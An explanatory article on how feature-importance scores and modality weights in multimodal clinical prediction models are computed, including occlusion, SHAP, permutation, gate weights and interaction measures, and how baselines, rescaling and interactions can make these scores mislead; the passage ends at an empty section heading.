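# Feature-importance scores in multimodal clinical prediction models: what they measure and when they mislead

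## What an importance score is, and the four questions it is asked to answer

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns information about a patient into a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, such as a malignant tumour. A prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as death within 48 hours. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for such models, describes their main use as supporting decisions about whether to refer a patient for more tests, how closely to monitor them, and when to start treatment.

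Many newer models are multimodal, meaning that they combine several data types, or modalities, such as images, drug records and numerical measurements (laboratory values, vital signs). Their developers often report how much each modality contributed. Any number that expresses such a contribution is an importance score. If the developers rescale the scores to add up to 100% across all modalities, each score becomes a relative weight.

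### From patient data to a probability

*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 multimodal models for intensive care. Eighty used structured data (anything that fits in a table), 54 used free text, 28 used images, 16 used waveforms such as the electrocardiogram, and two used video. The review classifies medications as structured data, along with vital signs and laboratory results, so a bar labelled "clinical data" can include drug records even when the label doesn't mention them.

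An image may have millions of pixels and a blood panel twenty numbers. Developers therefore give each data type its own encoder, a program that converts the data into a list of numbers of manageable length. An encoder for tables is simple. It puts measurements on a common scale and turns each category into a row of zeros and ones. It can encode a drug record the same way, with a 1 for each drug the patient received. For images, the usual encoder is a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in small patches and combines them into larger patterns. In *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) used pretrained networks for chest X-rays and clinical notes, summarised each time series with a few statistics, joined the resulting lists, and trained a decision-tree program on them.

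Part of the balance between data types comes from the lengths of these lists, which teams choose before training. *Deep Multi-modal Fusion of Image and Non-image Data in Disease Diagnosis* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes teams that copied or stretched the short clinical list, in some cases specifically to keep the long image list from overwhelming it.

Fusion is the step at which the model combines the data types. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three places where it can happen. In early fusion, developers join the inputs, or features they have already extracted, into one list and train a single model on it. Intermediate fusion also joins lists of features, but training keeps adjusting the encoders that produce them, so the image encoder learns to extract whatever helps most given the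 other data. In late fusion, each data type has its own complete model, and a rule such as an average or a vote combines the predictions. Yang and colleagues counted 54 intermediate, 14 early and 9 late designs among their 86. A late-fusion model that takes a weighted average contains an explicit weight for each data type, but an intermediate-fusion model usually doesn't, so anyone who wants such a weight has to construct it from outside the model.

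Researchers mostly judge the finished model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. For example, three malignant and four benign tumours can be paired in 12 ways, one of each kind per pair. A model that gives the malignant tumour the higher risk in 10 of those pairs has an AUC of 10/12, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

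The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, which is a limitation. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, an ovarian-tumour model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, but puts even women at extremely high risk below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery. The AUC also doesn't account for the consequences of wrong decisions, and they conclude that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

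### What a reader typically meets

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (Abir, Daly and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of importance scores. The model separates benign phyllodes tumours, which are rare breast growths, from borderline and malignant ones. Of the 81 patients, 16 had borderline or malignant tumours. The importance chart assigns 63% to ultrasound and 37% to clinical data.

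To get these figures, the researchers recorded the predicted probability of malignancy for each sample, then recorded it again with the image set to zero and again with the clinical features set to zero. They took the size of each change and rescaled the two to add up to 100%. Suppose a prediction of 0.80 drops to 0.30 without the image and to 0.50 without the clinical data. The changes are 0.50 and 0.30, so the relative weights are 62.5% and 37.5%. If another patient's prediction drops from 0.10 to 0.05 without the image and to 0.07 without the clinical data, the changes are ten times smaller but the relative weights are the same. The label "clinical data" can also mislead, because these data include tumour echogenicity, which is how bright the tumour looks on ultrasound.

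Soenksen and colleagues also published a bar for each data type. Their bars look similar but measure a different quantity, the amount each data type added to the AUC, which the researchers worked out by training 14,324 models on different combinations of inputs. Images contributed most to predicting ten chest diagnoses, while time series such as vital signs and laboratory values contributed most to predicting death within 48 hours and length of stay.

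A third common display ranks single inputs instead of data types, usually with SHAP. This software is based on the Shapley value, which is an input's contribution averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Using time-series chest radiographs and laboratory data by machine learning* examines whether a hospital bacterium has infected a patient's lungs or only settled there. One ranking in the paper includes length of stay, the number of antibiotic types, temperature, X-ray changes and blood results. The paper concludes that X-ray changes contributed more to the model than laboratory changes did.

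A local importance score explains one patient's prediction, and a global score summarises many patients. *Machine Learning‐Based Prediction of Mortality in Patients With Mitral Regurgitation* shows the usual pairing of a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values for the whole cohort with "waterfall" plots that build up the prediction for selected individuals. Averaging hides differences between patients. An input that raises the predicted risk by 0.10 in half the patients and lowers it by 0.10 in the rest has a mean absolute score of 0.10, and the bar doesn't show direction. An input that shifts the prediction by 0.50 in only one patient in fifty averages 0.01, so it would sit at the bottom of the global chart despite its large effect on that patient's prediction.

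### Four questions behind one bar

A clinician who reads "imaging 63%" could take it as the answer to any of these:

1. Response: what does this model respond to?
2. Information: what information about the outcome does this input carry?
3. Effect: would changing this input change the patient's outcome?
4. Action: should a clinician collect this input or act on it?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate response, information and effect by defining when an input is irrelevant to each. An input is irrelevant to the model's response if changing its value while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the prediction. It carries no information if knowing it does not change the probability of the outcome, though this definition must specify whether the other inputs are already known. It has no effect if intervening to change it would not change the outcome. Their scheme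 does not cover the action question, which also depends on costs, harms and alternatives.

Even in simple examples, a variable can be important in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the same laboratory value enters a model twice and the model averages the two copies. The model responds to both, yet neither copy adds information once the other is known. Or suppose a drug affects the outcome only by lowering blood pressure. Once the model has the blood pressure after treatment, the drug record adds nothing to the prediction, though the drug still changes what happens to the patient. Like a high score, then, a low score is weak evidence about whether a variable affects the outcome.

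### The case of a fever reading

*Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Boerman et al., 2022) presents a model that estimates the chance that an emergency patient's blood culture will grow a relevant pathogen. The model is a simple case because it uses no images, only age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. Temperature ranked highest by SHAP, ahead of creatinine and C-reactive protein, and high readings generally raised the predicted chance, which answers the response question for this model.

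It also helps answer the information question. The model had an AUC of 0.81 in patients outside its training data, 0.75 to 0.80 at three other hospitals, and 0.76 among 590 patients for whom it made predictions in real time. These figures measure performance with all the inputs together, and a strict answer for temperature would need a second model without it. Still, if predictions that depend most on temperature rank patients well in both Amsterdam and Boston, temperature very probably carries information about the culture result.

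That information depends on the outcome being predicted. *Fever Is Associated with Reduced, Hypothermia with Increased Mortality in Septic Patients* (Rumbus, Matics and colleagues, 2017) found that patients with sepsis who had a fever were less likely to die. So a reading of 39°C can raise the predicted chance of a positive culture in one model and lower the predicted risk of death from sepsis in another. The information also depends on the patient group. *Rinaldo Bellomo's seminal contribution to observational research using the ANZICS CORE registry* describes a 2012 study of intensive-care patients in which moderate fever was associated with better outcomes in those with an infection and worse outcomes in those without.

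Would lowering the temperature help? Paracetamol reduces fever but does not kill bacteria, so a patient who took some before arriving would probably get a lower predicted chance of a positive culture despite having the same infection. The 2012 findings led researchers to run HEAT, a randomised trial of paracetamol versus no paracetamol in critically ill adults with fever and suspected infection. According to the review *Let fever do its job*, the trial found no improvement in survival and no clear harm. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pool four trials with 1,236 patients, estimate 43 more deaths per 1,000 with fever treatment (95% confidence interval 48 fewer to 174 more), and suggest against such treatment. The interval is too wide to show that treatment has no effect, and a modest benefit remains possible, but nothing in these trials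 supports lowering a patient's temperature because the model ranks it first.

Another question is what clinicians should do. They should take the temperature, as they did before SHAP values existed, because it is quick and costs almost nothing. The harder decision is whether to skip the culture when the model's estimate is low. Schinkel and colleagues calculated that doctors could safely withhold at least 30% of cultures, but the doctors in the real-time evaluation could not see the predictions, so nobody had yet acted on one. Testing this decision requires a separate trial, and Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch research registry, lists a randomised one in which doctors omit the analysis if the predicted chance is below 5%. Tundra Space's *Appropriate Use of Blood Cultures in the Emergency Department Through Machine Learning*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives a planned enrolment of 7,584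 patients and an expected completion date of July 2027.

### Which question a score addresses

Most scores address the response question. The 63% for ultrasound is one example, because it is calculated from changes in the model's output, without using the true diagnoses. SHAP, as clinical papers usually run it, and integrated gradients also address this question. Integrated gradients adds up how steeply the prediction changes as the inputs move from a baseline (a stand-in value) to the patient's own values. Raskutti and colleagues point out that rises and falls along that path can cancel, so an input with a score of zero may still affect predictions.

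Some scores address the information question because they measure accuracy against real outcomes. Examples are the AUC contributions that Soenksen and colleagues computed and the loss of accuracy when developers refit a model without one input. These two measures can disagree. An input that adds nothing to the full model can still have a positive Shapley value, because that value also averages in what the input adds to combinations that lack the better inputs.

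No score can settle the effect question without further evidence, because every score is calculated only from a model and a set of patient records. Suppose two hospitals have identical records, but suppressing fever saves lives in one and does nothing in the other. The score would be the same for both. Telling them apart requires knowing how the values arose, and the clearest case is when they were randomised. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomised input has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no effect on it. "Causal" Shapley values require causal assumptions from the analyst, and they describe effects on the model's prediction, not on the patient's outcome. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for computing importance scores, also warns that the scores do not imply a causal effect.

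Researchers sometimes respect this limit and then go straight to practical recommendations. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after assisted reproduction, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is no evidence that modifying it would change the chance of a birth. It then offers its eight selected predictors as a guide to streamlining data collection. This is probably harmless for items that a fertility clinic records anyway. It is riskier for a scan or an assay that must be ordered and paid for, where there is little evidence to guide the choice. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 multimodal studies and found a median AUC gain of 0.042 over the strongest single-source model available. An estimated 22% assessed whether the model would improve decisions, three studies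 quantified the cost or burden of the added data, and none evaluated its model prospectively. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of AI on prostate MRI, plans a more useful comparison. The investigators will add each clinical predictor to the image model separately, measure the change in performance, and relate it to how hard that predictor is to obtain.

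## Find out which score was computed

The researchers in the phyllodes study got the 63% for ultrasound by setting inputs to zero and recording how far the predicted probability moved. If they had shuffled the images between patients, or read a weight off the fusion layer, they would probably have got a different figure for the same model and given it the same label. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and argue that all of them make assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

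A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from an image and clinical data, and its developers can replace either one with a stand-in:

| Data the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (stand-ins for both) | 0.10 |
| Image only | 0.30 |
| Clinical data only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

These four predictions support several different relative weights, depending on the formula.

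### Weights read off the fusion layer

Some models contain numbers that look like relative weights but may not show how much each input influences the prediction. For example, a late-fusion model might compute 0.6 times the image model's risk plus 0.4 times the clinical model's risk. If the image model's risks run only from 0.28 to 0.32 and the clinical model's run from 0.05 to 0.95, the image can move the final risk by at most 0.024. The clinical data can move it by up to 0.36, which is 15 times as much, even though the image has the larger weight.

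Attention and gate layers calculate new weights for each patient. The layer gives each data type a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of data type i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The layer then multiplies each data type's list of numbers by its weight and adds the lists together. Reading these weights requires no baseline or true outcomes. The weights describe the proportions in which the fusion layer mixed its inputs, but for several reasons these proportions may not match how much each data type influences the prediction.

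An input's contribution is its weight multiplied by what its list would add at full weight, so the input with the larger weight can contribute less. Say the image has a weight of 0.7 and the clinical data 0.3. At full weight, the image's list would add 0.1 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which many models add up evidence) and the clinical list would add 2.0. The image then contributes 0.07 and the clinical data 0.60. The inputs can also be interchangeable. If both lists carry the same content, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same output as 0.1 and 0.9.

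The streams may also be mixed before they reach the gate. *Semantic Context-aware Modality Fusion Transformer (SCOUT)* (Singh, Kapse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports from scanned tissue slides. Its average gate weights were about 0.5–0.6 for small image patches, 0.25–0.31 for diagnostic concepts and 0.14–0.22 for the whole slide. But the concept stream consists of patch features rescaled using a list of concepts that the model derives from the same slide, so part of the weight on concepts is weight on patches. Singh and colleagues advise against reading the gate values as causal explanations.

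The best-known evidence against attention weights as explanations comes from text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with the gradient (how steeply the output changes with an input) and with the change in output after leaving out a word. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts, they found no consistent correlation. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output similar, and they found many such alternatives.

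According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these results do not make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. Their own adversarial test still found alternative weights, so their reply only partly defends attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Gate weights also require no extra computation, because the model already produces them, and a weight near zero can be a warning that the model ignores a data type.

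Most of this debate concerns simple text models with a single attention layer, so the size of the problem in clinical fusion models is less certain, though the arithmetic above still applies to them. A gate weight is a reasonable way to monitor a fusion layer, but a claim about how much imaging contributed needs a test that changes the image. The alternative is to build the model so that contributions are part of its decision. *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026) presents such a design for hip dysplasia screening and reports accuracy comparable to or better than established fusion methods.

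### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when its developers shuffle one input between patients:

importance of i = accuracy on the original data − accuracy with i shuffled

The accuracy measure is often the AUC, and developers usually average the score over several shuffles. The baseline is another patient's value. To score a whole data type, developers should shuffle it as a block, so that one patient receives another's complete X-ray rather than pixels from many people.

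Suppose the AUC is 0.85 on the original data, 0.73 with the images shuffled and 0.80 with the clinical data shuffled. The scores are 0.12 and 0.05, or 71% and 29% after rescaling. They measure how much this model's accuracy depends on having the right patient's data. Because the calculation uses true outcomes, it comes closer than most scores to measuring how much information each input contains about the outcome, but it applies only to the model as trained. Informative images will score zero if the model never learned to use them. The model is also not retrained after the shuffling, so it cannot learn to compensate for the missing input as it could in an ablation.

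### Occlusion

Occlusion masks an input and records how much the prediction changes, as in the phyllodes study. For the patient in the table, masking the image lowers the predicted risk by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, and masking the clinical data lowers it by 0.50, to 0.30. The relative weights are therefore 55% and 45%. The two changes add up to 1.10, but the full prediction is only 0.70 higher than the prediction with no data. This model predicts its highest risks only when it has both inputs, so masking either one removes their joint effect, and occlusion counts that effect twice.

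Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, turned this into a normalised modality contribution. They mask one part of a data type at a time, add up the absolute changes in the output over all its parts, and average over patients. Call the result dᵢ for data type i. The contribution is

mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + … + dₙ)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The mask can be zeros or the average value. For tables they mask one entry at a time, and for images one patch at a time, so an eye model had 240 image patches against seven table entries.

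The score can depend on the size of the parts being masked. Suppose a lesion spans two patches and the model can recognise it from either one. Masking one patch at a time changes nothing, so the image scores zero, even though masking the whole image would lower the predicted risk by 0.50. If the model needs both patches, masking either one lowers the risk by 0.50, and the two effects add up to a score of 1.00, twice the effect of masking the whole image. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that using very small patches underestimates the image's importance, and say that choosing larger ones makes no substantial difference. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the score at two patch sizes.

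Their formula also adds up changes over every output of the model. In a chest X-ray model with 14 labels, the image patch that mattered most for "support devices" had the lowest average effect across all labels. An input's contribution to all outputs combined can thus differ greatly from its contribution to the one diagnosis a clinician cares about.

An importance score expressed as a percentage is not always a share of a total. Kawata, Iwao and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of oxygen supplementation by a deep-learning model*, combined chest CT with 62 clinical items in patients with COVID-19. For each item, they replaced the patient's value with the mean, took the absolute change in the output, averaged it over patients and multiplied by 100. Since they define the output as 1 or 0, a score of 5% would mean that the replacement reversed the prediction in one patient in 20. The 62 percentages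 need not add up to 100%, and none of them measures the importance of the CT scan.

### What stands in for a missing input

Every method that "removes" an input needs a baseline, and the choice can change the size of a score and even its sign. In a linear model, where each input adds a fixed amount per unit, the score is

score of i = coefficient × (patient's value − baseline value)

Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each 1 mg/dL of creatinine, and the patient's value is 2.0. Against a baseline of zero, which no real patient has, creatinine scores +1.0. Against a healthy value of 1.0 it scores +0.5, and against an average of 6.0 from a dialysis unit it scores −2.0. All three scores are correct, but each compares the patient with a different baseline.

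Zero is a popular baseline because it is easy to program, but its meaning is often arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains a prediction for a man from a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. Sex scores zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 if an otherwise equivalent model codes them as 1. The coding makes no difference when the baseline is the average, but the average of a yes/no item matches no actual patient. In the original hospital of the COVID-19 study, 35% of patients were short of breath, so the average is 0.35 on an item where each patient is either 0 or 1.

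For images, Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image. A black rectangle on a chest X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond more to its strangeness than to the loss of information. The same problem can arise with the lists of numbers that encoders produce inside a model. In *APOEFormer*, Nguyen, Woods and colleagues (2026) predict whether a person carries a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and they calculated SHAP scores for these lists against an all-zero baseline. Their encoders scale every list so that its squared entries add up to 1, so no real scan or blood panel produces a list of zeros.

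Many SHAP analyses average over values from many patients instead of using a single baseline. They draw these values either without regard to the known inputs (marginal values) or given those inputs (conditional values). Averaging avoids relying on one arbitrary stand-in, but researchers must still choose which patients to use. Sarpong and Commey sensibly argue that scores should depend on the baseline. This dependence becomes a fault when researchers present one result as the only possible one or don't state the baseline.

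### Integrated gradients

The gradient at a patient's own value can be misleading when the model's output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so an input that accounts for the whole prediction looks almost irrelevant. The same would happen with a lactate level so high that a further rise doesn't change the prediction.

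The solution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) is to add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient's values x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient, and the integral is the average slope between them. In the example, this gives the full 0.993. With several inputs, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's, a property called completeness. They measure how that difference divides among the inputs as all of them move together.

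The paper suggests a black image as a possible baseline for image models. The path then runs through dimmed versions of the patient's scan, which the model was probably never trained on. Integrated gradients also needs a model with usable gradients, so it can't explain decision-tree models, whose output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

### Shapley values with data types as players

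The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. Chen and colleagues compare it to dividing a company's profit among its employees according to what each adds to every possible team. For n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the payoff. The factorial term makes the result an average over every order in which the players could join. Exact calculation is feasible when the players are data types, because two data types need only four values of v and three need eight.

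The analyst must still choose the payoff, v. If v is the prediction for one patient, the table contains every number needed. Adding the image first raises the predicted risk by 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30), and adding it second raises the risk by 0.60 (from 0.20 to 0.80), for an average of 0.40. The clinical data raise the risk by 0.10 when added first and 0.50 when added second, for an average of 0.30. The two averages add up to 0.70, the total rise in risk, so the chart would show "imaging 57%, clinical data 43%". These shares describe what the model responded to in one patient, and they would be the same whether or not that patient survived.

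If v is accuracy, the figure describes how much each data type helped to separate patients with the outcome from those without it. Soenksen and colleagues used the AUC on test data as v and set its value for no data at 0.5. Suppose the AUC is 0.70 with images only, 0.78 with clinical data only and 0.82 with both. Images add 0.20 when they come first and 0.04 when they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.12. Clinical data add 0.28 when they come first and 0.12 when they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The chart would now show imaging at 38% and clinical data at 62%.

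Both charts could describe the same project, because a model can respond strongly to an input that only slightly improves its ranking of patients. Accuracy-based values can also be negative. Soenksen and colleagues treat small or negative values as a sign that the model extracted no useful information from that data type or picked up errors from it.

In any similar study, it is worth checking how the AUC for a data type was calculated. Here it was the average AUC of the models for that type's individual sources. If a data type has three sources with AUCs of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60, its AUC is counted as 0.67, though a team that had only this data type would surely use the best source. Averaging may therefore penalise a data type for having weak sources alongside a strong one.

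### From many feature scores to one figure

Most software scores individual features, such as laboratory values, pixels or patches. Someone must then combine these into a score for each type of data, and the usual ways of doing so can give opposite impressions. Suppose that, for one patient, creatinine scores +0.30, albumin scores −0.28 and the image scores +0.20. The laboratory data have a relative weight of 74% if their score is the sum of the absolute values (0.58), but 9% if it is the absolute value of the sum (0.02).

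The sum of absolute values shows how much the laboratory data moved the prediction in either direction, so an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the data at all needs this larger figure. A clinician who wants to know whether blood results drove the high risk needs the absolute value of the sum. It shows the net effect, which is small here because the two effects nearly cancelled.

Sums of absolute values also favour data types with many features. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* presents a model that predicts death within a year of joint replacement. Age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.407, compared with 0.162 for creatinine, the highest-ranked laboratory value. Yet laboratory values as a group accounted for about 28% of the total and demographic features for 24%, partly because of how many blood tests the model includes. The effect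 can be extreme with images, since 1,000 patches that each contribute a meaningless 0.001 add up to 1.0. Nguyen and colleagues instead average over the entries of each list, which avoids this problem but dilutes a strong signal in a few entries of a long list.

Treating each data type as one player is cleaner, but it can give a different result from scoring each feature separately and adding up the scores. Suppose a model predicts 1 if two blood results and an image sign are all abnormal, and 0 otherwise. If the three features are the players, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so the blood results together get 2/3. They get only 1/2 if the two data types are the players.

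The score also depends on whether the changes are averaged across patients before or after they are rescaled to percentages. Suppose masking the image changes one patient's prediction by 0.50 and another's by 0.01, while masking the clinical data changes them by 0.10 and 0.04. Averaging first gives the image 78% of the total importance. Rescaling first gives it 52%, because both patients then count equally, however much their predictions changed.

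Multimodal models add a further complication, because the fusion layer works on the encoders' lists and not on the original inputs. A chained explanation first divides credit among the entries of a list and then passes it back to the inputs behind them. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes the rescale rule, which does this in proportion:

score of input i = (score of h / change in h) × part of that change due to input i

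Here h is an entry in the list, and the changes are differences from the baseline. Suppose h rises from 2 to 6 and has a score of +0.20 at the fusion layer. If creatinine caused 3 of those 4 units and albumin caused 1, creatinine's score is +0.15 and albumin's is +0.05.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the rule to chains that combine neural networks, decision trees and linear models, such as a neural image encoder followed by a decision-tree model. The scores at each stage must add up to the change in that stage's output. The resulting scores approximate marginal Shapley values.

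Chaining can exaggerate effects that cancel. Suppose creatinine raises h by 3.0 and albumin lowers it by 2.9, and the net rise of 0.1 crosses a threshold in a decision tree, which gives h the same +0.20. The rule then assigns +6.0 to creatinine and −5.8 to albumin, in a model whose predictions cannot exceed 1. The signed total is still +0.20, but a chart that sums absolute values would show 11.8. Anyone who sums chained scores should therefore take absolute values only after summing.

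### What rescaling to 100% hides

Dividing by the total removes three pieces of information, the first of which is the sign. If the image raises a patient's risk by 0.40 and the clinical data lower it by 0.10, the chart shows 80% and 20%, and a reader can't tell that the clinical data lowered the risk.

Converting scores to percentages of their total also removes their absolute size, so tiny changes and large ones can produce the same chart. When the total is close to zero, small random differences between runs can change the percentages a lot.

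The chart also doesn't show how accurate the model is, unless the scores were computed from accuracy, and even then it shows only proportions. A useless model can still have a tidy importance chart. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) trained a network on random data with nothing to learn. Their method still attributed 58% of the network's behaviour to interactions between the two data types and the rest to the data types themselves.

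Developers can easily fix all of this by reporting the raw scores, with their signs, and the model's AUC next to the percentages. They already had the raw scores, because they rescaled them to get the percentages.

### Interactions between data types

In the patient from the table, the image alone raised the risk by 0.20 and the clinical data alone raised it by 0.10. Together they raised it by 0.70. The remaining 0.40 belongs to neither, since it appears only when the model has both. The Shapley value splits this amount equally. The Shapley–Taylor decomposition reports it separately:

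- image effect = v(image) − v(neither) = 0.20
- clinical effect = v(clinical) − v(neither) = 0.10
- interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(clinical) + v(neither) = 0.40

The shares are now 29%, 14% and 57%, with the 57% belonging to the interaction. In the Shapley chart, 57% was the share for imaging. A committee deciding whether the image is worth having would draw different conclusions from the two charts. According to the decomposition, the image is of limited use to this model without the clinical data.

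InterSHAP produces the same three terms when there are two data types. It averages each term over all patients, takes the absolute value, and reports the interaction as a share of the total. Because the averaging comes first, opposite effects in different patients cancel. If the interaction is +0.40 in half the patients and −0.40 in the rest, the global score is zero. InterSHAP's developers, Wenderoth and colleagues, chose this order to avoid inflated scores, and they also offer a local version for individual patients.

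Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data with a known answer. In one set, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two signs was present, so neither data type was informative alone. InterSHAP attributed 98.0% of a trained network's behaviour to interactions. It attributed 0.2% to interactions when one data type held all the information, and about 39% when both held the same information, so a sizeable interaction score doesn't prove that the data types complement each other. In the test that required interactions, the score fell to 88.8% with three data types and 64.1% with four. The networks had also become less accurate, which could explain the drop, but the researchers could not rule out the method itself as a cause.

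On intensive-care records, interactions between fixed patient details and time series made up 11–12% of the models' behaviour in predicting mortality, and 1–7% in predicting a group of diagnosis codes. These percentages also depend on the output scale. The four predictions in the table give an interaction share of 57% on the probability scale and 40% in log-odds. Both scales are valid, but a comparison between two models must use the same one.

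### Realistic counterfactuals as the baseline

With zeros, averages or other patients' scans as replacements, the model may be reacting to an odd input. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a counterfactual, a realistic altered version of the patient's own data that leads to a different prediction. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, works on models that classify an image together with text.

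The method first uses diffusion models, which generate realistic images or text, to propose edits. It keeps edits that change the predicted class, and checks that the class stays changed after the edited image is slightly corrupted and reconstructed. The edited image and text become the baseline. The method then runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited image and text, and applies the Shapley–Taylor formulas to the log-odds of the original prediction. If it finds several suitable edited pairs, it averages the results over them.

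To check the method against a known answer, Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of digits with text containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to predict the digit in the picture and another to predict the number in the text, so one needed only the image and the other only the text. Several methods then scored the same 100 inputs per classifier:

| Method | Classifier that needs the image: image / text / interaction | Classifier that needs the text: image / text / interaction |
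|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input value | 84% / 16% / – | 77% / 23% / – |
| KernelSHAP | 63% / 37% / – | 52% / 48% / – |
| MM-SHAP | 45% / 55% / – | 35% / 65% / – |
| InterSHAP | 91% / 2% / 7% | 2% / 92% / 6% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 88% / 5% / 7% | 5% / 89% / 7% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features, and MM-SHAP adds up such values by data type. For a classifier that needs only the image, the image's share ranges from 45% to 91% depending on the method. The gradient-based score gives the image more weight even for the classifier that needs only the text. The two methods that treat whole data types as players give the most accurate results, which is a good reason to ask developers to do the same.

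The results give less support to the idea that the realistic baseline was decisive, because InterSHAP did just as well without one. InterSHAP also matched the counterfactual method at detecting affected cases when Hasić and colleagues planted a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-ray studies and trained a classifier to exploit it. The image's share under the counterfactual method rose from 19% without the marker to 78% with it, and unusual shares from either method separated the affected cases from the others perfectly. The counterfactual method's advantage was in locating the problem. The overlap between the region it edited and the planted marker was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.15 for the best of the compared methods that could point to a region.

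The method can combine an original image with an edited text, or the reverse, and the two may contradict each other even when each is realistic. The baseline also depends on the model, because the method searches for edits that change that model's prediction. Two models may therefore have different baselines for the same patient. Hasić and colleagues warn that a changed prediction and a plausible appearance do not guarantee clinical validity. Each case took 45–71 seconds on one graphics processor, which is more practical for an audit than for use on a busy ward.

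They also tried a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 published dermatology cases. The image's share was 42% in the cases with the shortest descriptions and 16% in those with the longest. A relative weight for "imaging" may therefore depend as much on how detailed the notes were as on the pictures.

### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It covers the model and output, the grouping of features, the baseline, the method's settings, and tests of whether the score is stable and reflects the model. Multimodal figures need a few additions, mainly about where in the model the calculation took place and what happened to interactions. To identify a score, a reader needs at least the following:

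- **Method and output.** Which formula did the developers use, and did they apply it to a probability, log-odds, a yes/no prediction or the AUC? For a model with several outcomes, which one?
- **Grouping.** Did they score whole data types, patches or single features, and which items count as "clinical data"?
- **Baseline.** What replaced a missing input? If the values came from other patients, which patients, and did the known inputs restrict the choice?
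- **Place in the model.** Do the scores refer to the original inputs, the encoders' lists or the fusion layer?
- **Combination.** Did they take absolute values before or after adding up features and averaging over patients? Did they report interactions, split them or ignore them?
- **Raw values.** What were the signed scores before rescaling, how much did they vary between runs, and how accurate was the model?

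The same details help when two studies of similar models report different weights. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both used the same output, grouping and baseline, and that neither result is just sampling error, before concluding that the methods disagree.

A complete statement can be short, as in this example: "Imaging received 57% of the importance and clinical data 43%. These shares come from Shapley values for the predicted probability of death within 48 hours, with the two data types as players. We replaced missing data with data from 200 random training patients, averaged the signed values over 1,000 test patients (imaging +0.040, clinical data +0.030) and split the interaction equally between the two data types. The test AUC was 0.82."

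## Compare the score with the accuracy each data type adds

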